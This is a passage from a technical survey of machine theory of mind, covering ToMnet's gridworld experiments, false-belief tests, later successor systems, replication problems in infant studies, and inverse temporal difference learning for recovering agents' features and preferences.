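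A two-dimensional character embedding grouped the agents by preferred object, although ToMnet was never given their rewards. This also happened when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next action.

In the third version, 20% of the agents had a higher penalty of 0.5 per move. No object is worth more than 1, so these agents never gain by walking more than two extra steps to a better one. The others will walk 20 extra steps to a favourite object, for a total penalty of 0.2. Given an agent's long route to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange again from anywhere on a new map. Given a short route to the green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would go for whatever was nearby.

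A rough calculation shows why one short walk has this effect. For an agent with a favourite object, that object is the nearest one about a quarter of the time, while an agent with a high move cost almost always goes to the nearest object. Seeing one short walk therefore raises the probability that the agent has a high move cost from 20% to about $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times0.25)=50\%$.

### Agents that learned from reward

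The agents in the third experiment were neural networks that had learned their policies by reinforcement learning. They earned a reward for reaching a subgoal and another for then consuming their preferred object. There were three species:

- *Blind* agents could not see the map but remembered their own past actions and rewards.
- *Sighted, stateless* agents saw a 5×5 window around themselves and had no memory.
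- *Sighted, stateful* agents had both the window and a memory.

ToMnet trained on 120 agents and faced another 120 in the test. It saw four past episodes of each agent and part of a current one. The losses on the test agents show what each part of the network contributes (lower is better):

| Networks in use | Next action | Object consumed | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
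| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A loss of 1.12 for the next action means that ToMnet gave the true action a geometric mean probability of about 33%, and a loss of 0.73 means about 48%. The character net matters most for predicting the object, which makes sense because an agent's favourite never changes. The mental state net on its own helps little with this prediction but helps more with the next action.

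The losses for the successor representation are harder to interpret because even a perfect forecast would not score 0. For the agent that heads right from cell 3, the target is spread over three cells, so a perfect forecast has a loss of about 1.10 at $\gamma=0.9$. These losses are therefore useful only for comparing the rows with each other.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also shuffled the embeddings, so that the prediction net received one agent's current episode with another agent's character embedding. The action loss rose from 0.73 to 1.69, which is worse than the 1.61 from giving all five actions equal probability. The prediction net clearly relies on the character embedding, and it predicts less accurately with a wrong embedding than with none.

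With the right embeddings, ToMnet made different predictions for the three species on the same map. It predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn, that stateless agents would consume whatever they came across, and that stateful agents would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

### Squeezing the character embedding

The eight-number embeddings from this experiment had no structure that the researchers could make out, and embeddings with only two numbers made training go badly. They solved this with an *information bottleneck*, which makes it costly for the embedding to carry information. The character net now outputs a Gaussian distribution $q$ over embeddings instead of a single vector, and the loss has an extra term

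$$\beta\,D_{KL}\left(q(e_{\text{char}}\mid\text{past episodes})\,\|\,p(e_{\text{char}})\right).$$

The prior $p$ is the same standard Gaussian for every agent, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far $q$ departs from it. An entry of the embedding that carries no information about the agent adds no penalty. Encoding information in an entry adds to the penalty, so it reduces the total loss only if it improves the forecasts enough to outweigh that increase. The mental state embedding had the same kind of penalty. The weight $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.01 during training so that the network could learn to predict before it learned to limit the information it encoded.

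Four of the eight entries stayed at the prior. Of the other four, two separated the species and two separated the preferred objects. For blind agents, the entries for the preferred object also stayed at the prior, because a blind agent's behaviour can't show which object it would like.

The sighted, stateless agents unexpectedly formed two clusters. The researchers compared ToMnet's predictions for the centres of the clusters and found that one group explored anticlockwise and the other clockwise. The agents had learned the two classic ways to get around a maze without memory, following the left wall or following the right wall. ToMnet separated the groups without labels, but people had to work out how they differed.

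### How favourable the setup was

The figures for new agents are almost the same as for the training agents, with action losses of 0.73 and 0.72, but the two groups were closely related. The researchers trained 33 networks for each kind of agent, kept the 20 that earned the most reward, and randomly assigned ten to training and ten to testing. They then made four versions of each network by swapping the objects in its input, so that an agent that preferred blue became one that preferred pink. The 120 test agents therefore come from only 30 independently trained networks, all with the same design and task as the training agents. The result shows that ToMnet can recognise new individuals of a known species. The best evidence about unknown species is the experiment with random agents, where its predictions got worse.

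ToMnet also received the whole map as input, including the parts hidden from the agents. It had to account for agents having less information than it did, which mattered in later experiments where objects moved out of an agent's sight, but never for agents having more. ToMnet did not act in the environment, so the agents had no reason to react to it. The agents carried no memories between episodes, so their past behaviour was always a representative sample of how they would behave in the current one.

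ToMnet needed a lot of training data. Every version except the one for random agents trained on two million batches of 16 examples. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who found that an infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months. Most of the data is needed before the observer encounters the agent it has to predict. A single episode of that agent's behaviour may then be enough to predict what it will do.

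### Character as a set of weights

In ToMnet, the character embedding is one of the inputs to a prediction net whose weights are the same for every agent. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trait-ToM, in which a second network takes the character embedding as input and outputs the weights of two layers of the prediction net. The same view of a maze can then push the forecast in opposite directions for two agents, because a weight can be positive for one and negative for the other. Trait-ToM keeps ToMnet's loss for the successor representation.

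The two systems were compared on 32 kinds of agent that had to pick up a key and take it to a door of their favourite colour. The agents differed in colour preference, in how far they could see, and in whether they searched at random or tested guesses about where things were. The observer predicted both the agent's next action and its current intention, which was to find something, go to it or pick it up. During training, the observer was shown the agents' intentions.

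When trained on a mix of all kinds of agent, Trait-ToM predicted the intentions of guess-testing agents with 82% accuracy, and ToMnet did so with 76%. Their accuracy in predicting these agents' next actions differed by only one percentage point, which is less than the variation between training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a more realistic schedule, in which the observer was trained on one type of agent for 30,000 steps and then never again. Both systems did much worse. When the random searchers came first, accuracy on their intentions fell from 88% with mixed training to 37% for ToMnet, and from 91% to 47% for Trait-ToM. Generating the weights helps, but this kind of meta-learning evidently depends on training on the whole population throughout.

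In another test, the maze contained obstacles that only the agents could see. Even this small gap in the observers' view lowered both observers' accuracy, by one to three percentage points on intentions and three to six on next actions.

### An observer that joins in

In *ToMCAT*, Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025) put a ToMnet inside an agent that had to cooperate with the agent it was predicting. The two agents prepared and served soup in a version of the video game Overcooked. Each agent's reward was a sum of features weighted by its preferences, and the researchers wrote seven preference vectors, including ones for a cook, a server and a follower. The observer saw only part of the kitchen. It received its own preferences as an input, because what a teammate does depends on whom it is working with. A separate planning network then used the ToMnet's embeddings to plan for both agents.

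This character net averages the vectors from past episodes instead of summing them, as Trait-ToM's does. An average can handle any number of episodes, but it discards how many there were. In the experiment with random agents and $\alpha=3$, an agent whose only observed step was to the left has a 25% chance of stepping left next, while an agent that went left in all ten observed steps has a 52% chance. Averaging identical vectors gives the same result in both cases, whereas a sum can distinguish them.

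Given four past episodes of the teammate, the ego agent earned an average of 23.5 points for the team, with each soup worth 20 points. An agent that planned with only its own preferences earned 14.2, and pairs of agents trained together earned 42. Without past episodes, the ego agent had to compute the character embedding from what it saw during the game, and its score fell to 12.5, no better than planning with only its own preferences. Even in this condition, the teammates came from the population used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would work with a new kind of teammate.

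### Other ways to encode an agent

The ToMnet variant in *AGENT* (2021) describes a scene as a graph with a node for each agent, object and obstacle, and takes the character embedding from the agent's node. It predicts a whole trajectory and has no successor representation. *TransAM* (2025) is for ego agents that see only their own surroundings. Its encoder takes the ego agent's own trajectory as input, and during training a second network uses the encoder's output to reconstruct what the other agents saw and did. Only the encoder is needed after training, so the ego agent can act without access to that information.

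Some recent systems replace the character embedding with named quantities. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to assign a probability to each of a fixed set of intentions, such as picking up an onion. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi et al., 2026) gives beliefs and desires separate outputs that a user can edit. Both systems need correct labels for these quantities during training, whereas ToMnet's character embedding needs no labels.

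The largest reported improvement over ToMnet is in *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). Its model uses three layers of hidden variables to predict where simulated pedestrians are going on a campus map with 3,185 locations. After a quarter of the walk, the model's Brier score (a squared error between 0 and 2, lower is better) was 0.10, compared with 0.86 for ToMnet.

This comparison calls for caution. HiVAE's score hardly changed between a quarter and 95% of the walk, which is strange for a model meant to infer the destination from the path. ToMnet still scored 0.72 near the end, much worse than a simple Bayesian model's 0.42, so ToMnet may have been a poor fit for the task. The same 100 pedestrians appear in both training and testing. HiVAE treats all agents identically, and its designers plan to add character embeddings like ToMnet's.

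Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, abandoned the vector altogether. Their method, ROTE, asks a large language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, such as "patrol the edge of the grid". It then weights each program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the actions $a_i$ that the agent took after the observations $o_i$:

$$p(\lambda\mid\text{history})\propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda).$$

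Each program assigns probability $1-\epsilon$ to one action per step and splits the remaining $\epsilon$ equally among the others. With six possible actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02, so a single error reduces the weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly.

ROTE's prior comes from the language model and its instructions to keep the code short, rather than from a population of training agents. In a gridworld with ten scripted agents, ROTE predicted actions better than a recurrent network modelled on ToMnet. It also did better at predicting an agent's next ten actions in one gridworld after observing 20 steps in another. The recurrent network had only about 900 recorded trajectories to learn from, a tiny fraction of what ToMnet used, so the comparison mainly shows that programs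 work well when data are scarce.

ROTE forecasts by running the programs forward, which gives full trajectories, including the timing and order that a successor representation leaves out. ROTE was less accurate than people at predicting agents with a goal, such as one that moves all the pink blocks into a corner. In a household simulator where agents could see only part of their surroundings, the most rigid version, which had to describe every agent with a fixed set of states and transitions, did significantly worse than free-form code.

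## What passing a false-belief test shows

An agent that remembers where it last saw an object will go to the wrong place if the object has moved since. To test whether ToMnet accounts for such mistakes, Rabinowitz and colleagues needed agents that make them, so they reused the mazes that contained a subgoal. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly swap places at random.

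These agents had a memory and the same 5×5 window as before. If the objects traded places outside this window, the agent received the same input as if they had stayed put, so it took the same next step. The agents had experienced such swaps during their own training and had learned to correct themselves later in the walk.

The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on another 40. As before, each group came from only ten independently trained networks. ToMnet again received four past episodes and the whole map, so its input included every swap. The input did not indicate how far the agent could see.

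### The gridworld Sally-Anne test

In the hand-made version of the test, an agent sees its preferred blue object, has to walk away from it to reach the subgoal, and would normally turn back to the left afterwards. The researchers forced the agents along this path and varied its length, so that the blue object's old position was sometimes still in view from the subgoal and sometimes not. They then measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

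$$\Delta\pi_L=\frac{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})-\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})}.$$

If the old position was within two cells, the agents saw the swap and became much less likely to turn back. If it was further away, the swap made no difference. ToMnet's predictions showed the same pattern. After a distant swap, it still predicted that the agent would head for the old position, although the blue object was no longer there on ToMnet's own map.

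The researchers also tested swaps in ordinary mazes. They let the agents walk to the subgoal, kept the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way, and compared what happened next with and without a swap. They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

$$D_{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

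With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The agents often changed their next action after a swap within two cells, but never after one they couldn't see. ToMnet also predicted larger changes for closer swaps, but the predicted change shrank gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero at the edge of the window. It therefore predicted slight reactions to swaps the agents couldn't have seen. The paper reports these results as curves, so there is no pass rate to compare with the percentage of children who answer correctly.

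The pattern was clearer when ToMnet trained on agents with windows of different sizes and had to infer from past episodes how far each agent could see. It learned to tell agents with a 3×3 window from those with larger windows, but hardly distinguished 7×7 from 9×9.

This experiment also showed that an agent's next action is an imperfect sign of what it has noticed. Agents with a 3×3 window reacted more strongly than agents with a 9×9 window to a swap right beside them. The researchers suspect that an agent with a small window has to react at once, because its next step may take the object out of view. In one example, the blue object appeared directly above an agent with a 5×5 window. The agent hardly changed its next action, but after one more step it almost always went back for the object.

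### A false belief in the corridor

Longer forecasts can capture such delayed reactions. Suppose the corridor contains only water, and an agent in cell 3 correctly believes the water is in cell 5. The agent can see only its own cell. Somebody then moves the water to cell 1. The agent walks right, finds nothing in cell 5, turns round and reaches the water on its sixth move. If it had known about the change, it would have reached it on its second.

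At a discount of 0.9, the successor feature for water in cell 3 is therefore $0.9^5\approx0.59$ instead of 0.9, and at a discount of 0.5 it is $0.5^5\approx0.03$ instead of 0.5. A forecast of which object the agent consumes would not show this difference, since the agent ends up at the water either way.

ToMnet's tests instead compared the same agent's future with and without the swap. The table shows both comparisons for the corridor. The last two columns give the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agent's successor representations with the water moved and with it left in cell 5, normalised as in ToMnet.

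| Discount | Water, if the agent knows | Water, if it doesn't | Change in places visited, if it knows | Change, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

An agent that doesn't know about the move takes the same first two steps as it would if the water had stayed in cell 5. At a discount of 0.5, these steps make up most of the forecast, so the forecast barely changes. At 0.99, the walk back counts almost as much as the walk out. ToMnet's successor representations behaved similarly in the ordinary mazes. ToMnet predicted that swaps out of view would lead to corrections later, even when the swaps had little effect on the next action.

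The example also shows that the state of the world alone no longer determines the forecast. The agent passes through cell 4 twice, and the water is in cell 1 both times, but the correct forecast for reaching it is 0.66 on the way to cell 5 and 0.81 on the way back. A successor representation with one row per cell can't hold both numbers. The forecast needs the agent's belief as another input, or at least a record of the episode so far. In ToMnet, the mental state embedding can provide that record.

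### Predicting what the agents report

ToMnet as described so far has no output for beliefs, so the researchers added one. They first gave the agents an extra output that estimated, for each object, the probability that it was in each of the 121 cells or gone. The agents learned to make these estimates from what they had seen during the episode. When objects were swapped out of the agents' view, the agents still reported the old positions.

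ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with small windows would report more false beliefs, though its predictions again did not change sharply at the edge of the window.

An agent computes both its reports and its actions from the same memory. The reports do not cause the actions, so an agent could in principle report one thing and act on another. *Machine Theory of Mind* also points out that the method will probably not scale in its current form, because it needs access to other agents' beliefs during training and no observer can predict someone's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

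### From correct predictions to beliefs

It is tempting to conclude from the Sally-Anne results that ToMnet represents beliefs. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. After a swap out of view, the agent acts on a false belief about where its preferred object is.
2. ToMnet predicts what the agent does, although its own input shows where the object really is.
3. An observer can do this only if it represents what the agent believes separately from what is true.

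Therefore, ToMnet represents the agent's beliefs.

The evidence that the agents act on false beliefs is stronger in the hand-made test than in the ordinary mazes. An agent whose input is the same with and without a swap will take the same next action, even if it has no memory and so can't have a belief about an object out of view. An unchanged action therefore shows only that the agent is unaware of the swap. In the hand-made test, the agent also heads back towards an object it can no longer see, which requires a memory of where the object was.

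The second premise is roughly right, given the soft boundary. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

A simple visibility rule, ignoring any change more than two cells away from the agent, would be enough for the ordinary mazes. For the hand-made test, the observer must also remember where the blue object was before the swap, which ToMnet can get from earlier in the episode. Neither step requires the observer to represent the agent's view of the world. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) raise a similar problem about toddlers, who could pass some non-verbal tests by tracking only whether another person knows something.

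One can reply that nobody gave ToMnet the rule. It had to learn that sight matters and estimate each agent's visual range from the agent's behaviour. When it combines an outdated position with a particular agent's preferences to predict where that agent will go, its record serves many of the functions we expect of a representation of belief.

I think this reply has some force, but it depends on how far the record generalises.

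Agents can also form beliefs about things they have never seen. Suppose the food is back in cell 1 of the corridor, the water is in cell 5, and the agent can see neighbouring cells. Somebody then swaps the food and the water. When the thirsty agent reaches cell 4, it sees food in cell 5 and may infer that the water is now in cell 1. An observer that tracks beliefs can predict that the agent will walk directly to cell 1, while one that only remembers where the agent last saw the water cannot. ToMnet's mazes must contain similar cases, because the objects trade places, but the published tests don't examine them separately.

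Another objection is that ToMnet merely learned what agents do after a swap. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin raise it in a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They built an open-source variant of ToMnet, ToMnet-N, which predicts a path one action at a time and trains on more varied maps. It predicted paths accurately, including in a version of the Sally-Anne test. They attribute this accuracy mainly to pattern recognition, noting that false-belief scenarios made up about 10% of the training data.

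The paper gives no accuracy figures and describes no experiment that could distinguish pattern recognition from inference about mental states. ToMnet-N also lacks a mental state net, so it may pass the test differently from ToMnet.

Rabinowitz and colleagues had already run a control that bears on the objection. They trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes without swaps, then tested it with swaps. The curves had the same shape as before, which the researchers called their most surprising result. This ToMnet had never seen a swap in training, so it can't have memorised how agents react to one.

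However, the control doesn't rule out the visibility rule. Even in a maze where nothing moves, an agent with a 5×5 window won't turn towards an object six cells away that it hasn't already seen. ToMnet could learn from these walks that distant objects affect an agent's path less, which would also help it predict what the agent does after a swap.

*Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a different criticism of the setup. ToMnet sees the whole gridworld and is always trained on the same type of question, what the agent will do next, which effectively tells it what to pay attention to. People often have to notice for themselves that someone else's belief matters. The objection doesn't settle what ToMnet represents once it is given the question, but it limits the comparison with everyday human understanding.

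The results also provide little evidence about successor features in particular. The hand-made test measured next actions, which ToMnet predicts with a separate output. The researchers did not repeat the false-belief tests without successor representations, so it is unclear whether learning them helped. A successor representation can reflect a false belief without containing it as a separate part, because it mixes the agent's belief with its preferences and the layout of the maze.

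Showing that a network uses a representation of belief would require changing only that representation and checking that the predictions change accordingly. The closest test of ToMnet came from the earlier experiment with three species of agent, where replacing the mental state embedding with one from another episode raised the action loss from 0.73 to 1.20. This shows that the network uses its record of the current episode, but that record may include much besides beliefs, such as the agent's path and its progress towards the subgoal.

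### A test that requires a longer memory

In ToMnet's test, the swap happens soon after the agent has seen its preferred object. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, made the test harder by putting more time and distractions in between. Their maze has three rooms, and the observer can see only the room the agent is in:

- The agent starts in a room with several keys and learns where they are.
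- It walks through a room with balls, which serve as distractors.
- In the last room it finds a box, whose colour determines which key it needs.
- On its way back, the keys may trade places while neither the agent nor the observer can see them.

When the agent re-enters the key room, the observer sees the keys' new positions and has to predict the agent's successor representation. To do this, the observer needs to remember the colour of the box and where the keys were at the start. Past episodes don't reveal which key the agent wants, though they can show how far it sees.

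The researchers' own observer, ToMMY, stores moments from past episodes in a searchable memory. It picks the ten moments of the current episode that best match the present situation and uses them to look up similar moments in the past. A second step reweights these ten moments. In some examples, this shifted the emphasis from the ball room towards the rooms with the keys and the box.

The test scores successor representations directly, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and ToMMY's were closer to the truth than ToMnet's. The agents' beliefs are also known, because the researchers programmed the agents to hold beliefs about where objects are and to revise those beliefs when an object turns out to be missing.

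An observer can score badly because it has forgotten the old positions of the keys and can't recognise the false belief, or because it has forgotten the colour of the box and can't identify the key the agent is seeking. The overall divergence doesn't separate these errors. The result shows that a better memory helps in a long episode, but it doesn't rule out the visibility rule as an explanation.

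### Editing a belief

The model in Doering and colleagues' *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* allows the missing kind of test. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places in six categories, such as food and study. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may falsely believe that some are closed. The pedestrian first picks a category according to its preferences, then a place in that category that it believes is open.

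The model estimates a pedestrian's preferences $\hat\pi$ from ten past walks. It estimates the beliefs $\hat b$ by also looking at five recent ones, since someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it is closed. A final network predicts the destination from these two estimates and a summary $z_\tau$ of the current walk:

$$\hat g=f(\hat\pi,\hat b,z_\tau).$$

Past walks affect the prediction only through the estimated preferences and beliefs. A user can therefore mark a place as closed in $\hat b$, run $f$ again, and see how the prediction changes.

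Halfway through a walk, the model's top choice was the true destination 36% of the time for both familiar and new pedestrians, compared with 4% by chance. At the end of the walk, it was right 56% and 57% of the time, respectively. With new pedestrians and unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs, it scored 38% at the halfway point, while a network trained with the same labels but allowed to bypass the estimates scored 29%. This advantage did not hold in a comparison over five training runs on ordinary test walks, where the unrestricted network scored 25% and the model scored 20%.

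The model is much less successful at identifying beliefs. It classified 76% of places correctly as believed open or closed, but pedestrians believe about 86% of places are open, so always answering "open" would do better. A more useful measure is the F1 score for places believed closed, which combines the share of those places the model finds with the share of its "closed" answers that are correct. The model scored 33% on the validation data, compared with 0% for always answering "open" and about 24% for always answering "closed".

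The F1 score on the test data was 39%, and it rose to 52% in a version of the simulation with many more false beliefs. Much of the rise came from high scores being easier to get in that version, where always answering "closed" would score 46%. Doering and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign that a lack of examples had held the model back.

Editing the beliefs had a small effect. When the researchers marked the true destination as closed halfway through a walk, its predicted probability fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulation, a pedestrian never chooses a place it believes is closed, so a correct model would have lowered the probability to zero. When the researchers averaged each pedestrian's results before testing, only the effect for new pedestrians was clearly significant. Replacing the preferences had a much larger effect, raising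 the probability of the newly preferred category by 14 to 34 percentage points on average.

The researchers also compared the edited predictions with what the simulated pedestrian would do if it had the edited belief. The model's top choice matched the pedestrian's new destination in 6 to 9% of cases, and its top five included that destination in 35 to 37%. This was better than a shuffled baseline, but the model was still far from reliable at predicting what someone would do if they believed something else.

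A version of the model without beliefs predicted destinations about as well as the full model, to within one percentage point. An observer in this simulation can therefore predict agents with false beliefs without representing those beliefs. The result is only limited evidence against the argument about ToMnet, because the simulation has few places and most walks would have gone the same way without the false beliefs. In the Sally-Anne test, by contrast, the false belief determines which way the agent turns.

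The model needs labels for preferences and beliefs during training, and only a simulation can supply them. Doering and colleagues suggest that real data might offer substitutes. For example, if commuters change their route only after a public announcement that a station is closed, the change is evidence of what they now believe.

### The infant tests behind the design

Rabinowitz and colleagues modelled their test on experiments with infants and apes, who can't explain what they think someone else believes. Researchers instead record where the subjects look in anticipation, or whether they look longer at an unexpected action. Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise tested ToMnet's grasp of false beliefs through its predictions of behaviour. But since 2018, attempts to repeat the infant and ape experiments have often failed.

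*Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* (Kulke and colleagues, 2018) repeated four influential anticipatory-looking tasks with the original materials. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it no longer did so once confounds were removed. Performance on one task did not correlate with performance on another, although we would expect it to if the tasks all measured the same ability.

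*Machine Theory of Mind* cites a 2007 experiment with 20 two-year-olds. A woman watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. After she turned away, the puppet took the ball out and left with it. Most of the children looked towards the box where she should have expected to find the ball. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 160 children in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, and two of the original researchers took part.

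Ninety children paid enough attention to be included, but only 49 of them looked to the correct side in a practice trial where the woman had seen everything. Of these 49, 22 looked to the correct side in the false-belief trial, which is no better than chance. The failure in the practice trial suggests that the method doesn't reliably get toddlers to anticipate actions. It therefore can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

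Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, had also failed twice to reproduce the result in young children. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested two-year-olds and could not replicate the results of an anticipatory-looking task or of an interactive task, which does not rely on eye movements. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, used another interactive task, in which participants have to work out which toy an adult wants after someone has secretly swapped two toys. Only adult participants showed any sign of using the other person's false belief to solve it.

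None of this changes what ToMnet predicted, but it weakens the case for crediting ToMnet with understanding false beliefs by analogy with infants. ToMnet cannot take the verbal tests that children pass from about age four, which remain robust according to Wenzel and colleagues.

According to *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies*, the replicable non-verbal evidence comes largely from simpler tests of whether subjects track what others know, rather than what they falsely believe. ToMnet's test in ordinary mazes is closer to this kind, since it measures whether an agent is aware of a change. Even on these simpler tests, the evidence for toddlers is uncertain. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) found that the eye movements of 703 adults differed depending on whether a person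 knew where something was, but those of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted.

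## Learning several agents' successor features from their recorded behaviour

ToMnet has to train on many other agents before it can predict a new one. A car in traffic instead has data on what a few particular drivers do, but not on where they are going or what they care about. Filos and colleagues designed *inverse temporal difference learning* (ITD) for this situation. It uses recordings without rewards to recover a set of features that all the agents share, along with successor features and a preference vector for each agent.

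### What "off-policy" means here

Carvalho and colleagues describe this as learning from *off-policy data*, meaning data from a policy other than the one the learner is currently following. The recordings are off-policy because the other drivers, not the ego agent, produced them.

The more common definition compares two other policies. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes the *target policy*, whose values the learner wants to know, from the *behaviour policy*, which chose the actions in the data. When an observer estimates an agent's successor features from that agent's own recordings, these policies are the same. The next action in the update comes from the policy being predicted, so the observer doesn't need to know the policy or correct for a difference between them.

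Forecasting another agent's future from one's own experience is much harder. Suppose the observed agent always goes right, but the ego agent can learn only from its own walks, in which a coin toss decides each step. After stepping from cell 3 to cell 4, the ego agent turns back half the time, which the other agent would never do. If the ego agent uses its own next actions in the update, its forecast of water for a step right from cell 3 will be 0.60 instead of 0.9.

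The usual correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies the weight of a walk at every step by

$$\rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy and $b$ the behaviour policy. Going on from cell 4 to the water gets a weight of $1/0.5=2$, and turning back gets a weight of 0. Half of the walks now contribute $2\times0.9$ and the other half nothing, so the average is 0.9, as it should be.

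This correction requires the ego agent to have tried every action the other agent takes. It can also be very noisy, because the weights multiply. If the other agent walked ten cells in a straight line, only one in 1,024 walks chosen by coin toss would match, and that walk would have a weight of 1,024. Carvalho and colleagues point out that leaving the correction out avoids this high variance but introduces bias.

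The larger problem is that the ego agent must know $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that the other agent would take action $a$ in state $s$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner can estimate an unknown behaviour policy from the data. This doesn't help when the other agent didn't produce the data. The problem doesn't arise when the learner chooses the target policies itself. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) describes Horde, an architecture in which a robot learns many predictions about many policies from a single stream of experience. Each prediction has a specified policy, so the robot can check what that policy would do.

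### From choices to features

ITD receives recordings of states and actions, each with a label $k$ for the agent that produced it. It assumes that agent $k$ chooses actions by a *softmax* over their values:

$$\pi^k(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\psi^k(s,a)^{\top}w^k\right)}{\sum_{b}\exp\left(\psi^k(s,b)^{\top}w^k\right)}.$$

The model gives better actions a higher probability, but worse ones remain possible. For the agent that always goes right, the successor features in cell 3 are $(0,0.9)$ for a step right and $(0,0.729)$ for a step left. With $w=(0,1)$, the model predicts a step right with probability $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9}+e^{0.729})\approx0.54$. With $w=(0,10)$, the scores are 9 and 7.29, and the probability rises to 0.85. Both preference vectors describe an agent that wants only water. The direction of $w$ represents what the agent wants, and its size represents how consistently the agent pursues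 it. The coin-tosser, which had no useful code in Borsa and colleagues' scheme, gets $w=(0,0)$.

These figures use the successor features of an agent that always acts consistently. An agent that goes right only 54% of the time has different successor features, which change its choices. If we solve for a policy that matches its own successor features, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.87. The first probability rises more because an inconsistent agent that steps left may well end up at the food and never drink, so its first step matters more.

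Training uses two losses. The *behavioural cloning loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi^k(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

ToMnet is trained with the same kind of loss on next actions, but here the probability must be computed from the product $\psi^{\top}w$. If an agent goes right on 85% of its visits to cell 3, the loss is lowest when the score for right exceeds the score for left by $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx1.7$. Scores of 101.7 and 100 therefore fit as well as 1.7 and 0.

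The *inverse temporal difference loss* links these scores to features of single steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ITD}=\mathbb{E}\left\|\psi^k(s_t,a_t)-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,\tilde{\psi}^k(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right\|.$$

The tilde marks a copy of the successor features that stays fixed during the update. Ordinary temporal difference learning starts with known features and adjusts $\psi$ to fit them. ITD starts with a $\psi$ that explains the agent's choices and infers the features that would produce it, hence the "inverse" in its name. In the corridor, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 gives $\phi=(0,0.9)-0.9\times(0,1)=(0,0)$, and the step from cell 4 to cell 5 gives $(0,1)$. From this, the observer can discover that something desirable happens on the last step without being told about the water. The loss also adjusts $\psi$, so the two estimates move towards each other. Each agent has its own $\psi$ and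 $w$, but all of them share $\phi$, so the features have to fit all the agents' behaviour at once.

Many sets of features would do this equally well. If we double every feature and halve every preference, the rewards stay the same. We can also mix features and undo the mixing in $w$. ITD therefore adds an *L1 penalty*, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$, which favours preference vectors with few non-zero entries, so that each feature tends to stand for one thing. In Filos and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the method less sensitive to the number of features but had little effect on overall performance. Because features can be rescaled, the size of one agent's $w$ is informative only in comparison with other agents that share the same features.

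For each batch of recordings, the algorithm first adjusts $\psi^k$ and $w^k$ to reduce the cloning loss and the penalty, then adjusts $\phi$ and $\psi^k$ to reduce the inverse temporal difference loss. It doesn't need a simulator or any contact with the agents. The estimated reward of agent $k$ is $\phi(s,a)^{\top}w^k$.

### Why the rewards are not unique

Filos and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that minimising both losses recovers each agent's reward only up to a scale factor and a *shaping* term. The scale factor comes from the agent's temperature $\nu$, which is higher for agents that choose more randomly. If $Q$ holds the agent's true action values, the cloning loss is lowest when

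$$\psi(s,a)^{\top}w=\tfrac{1}{\nu}Q(s,a)+F(s).$$

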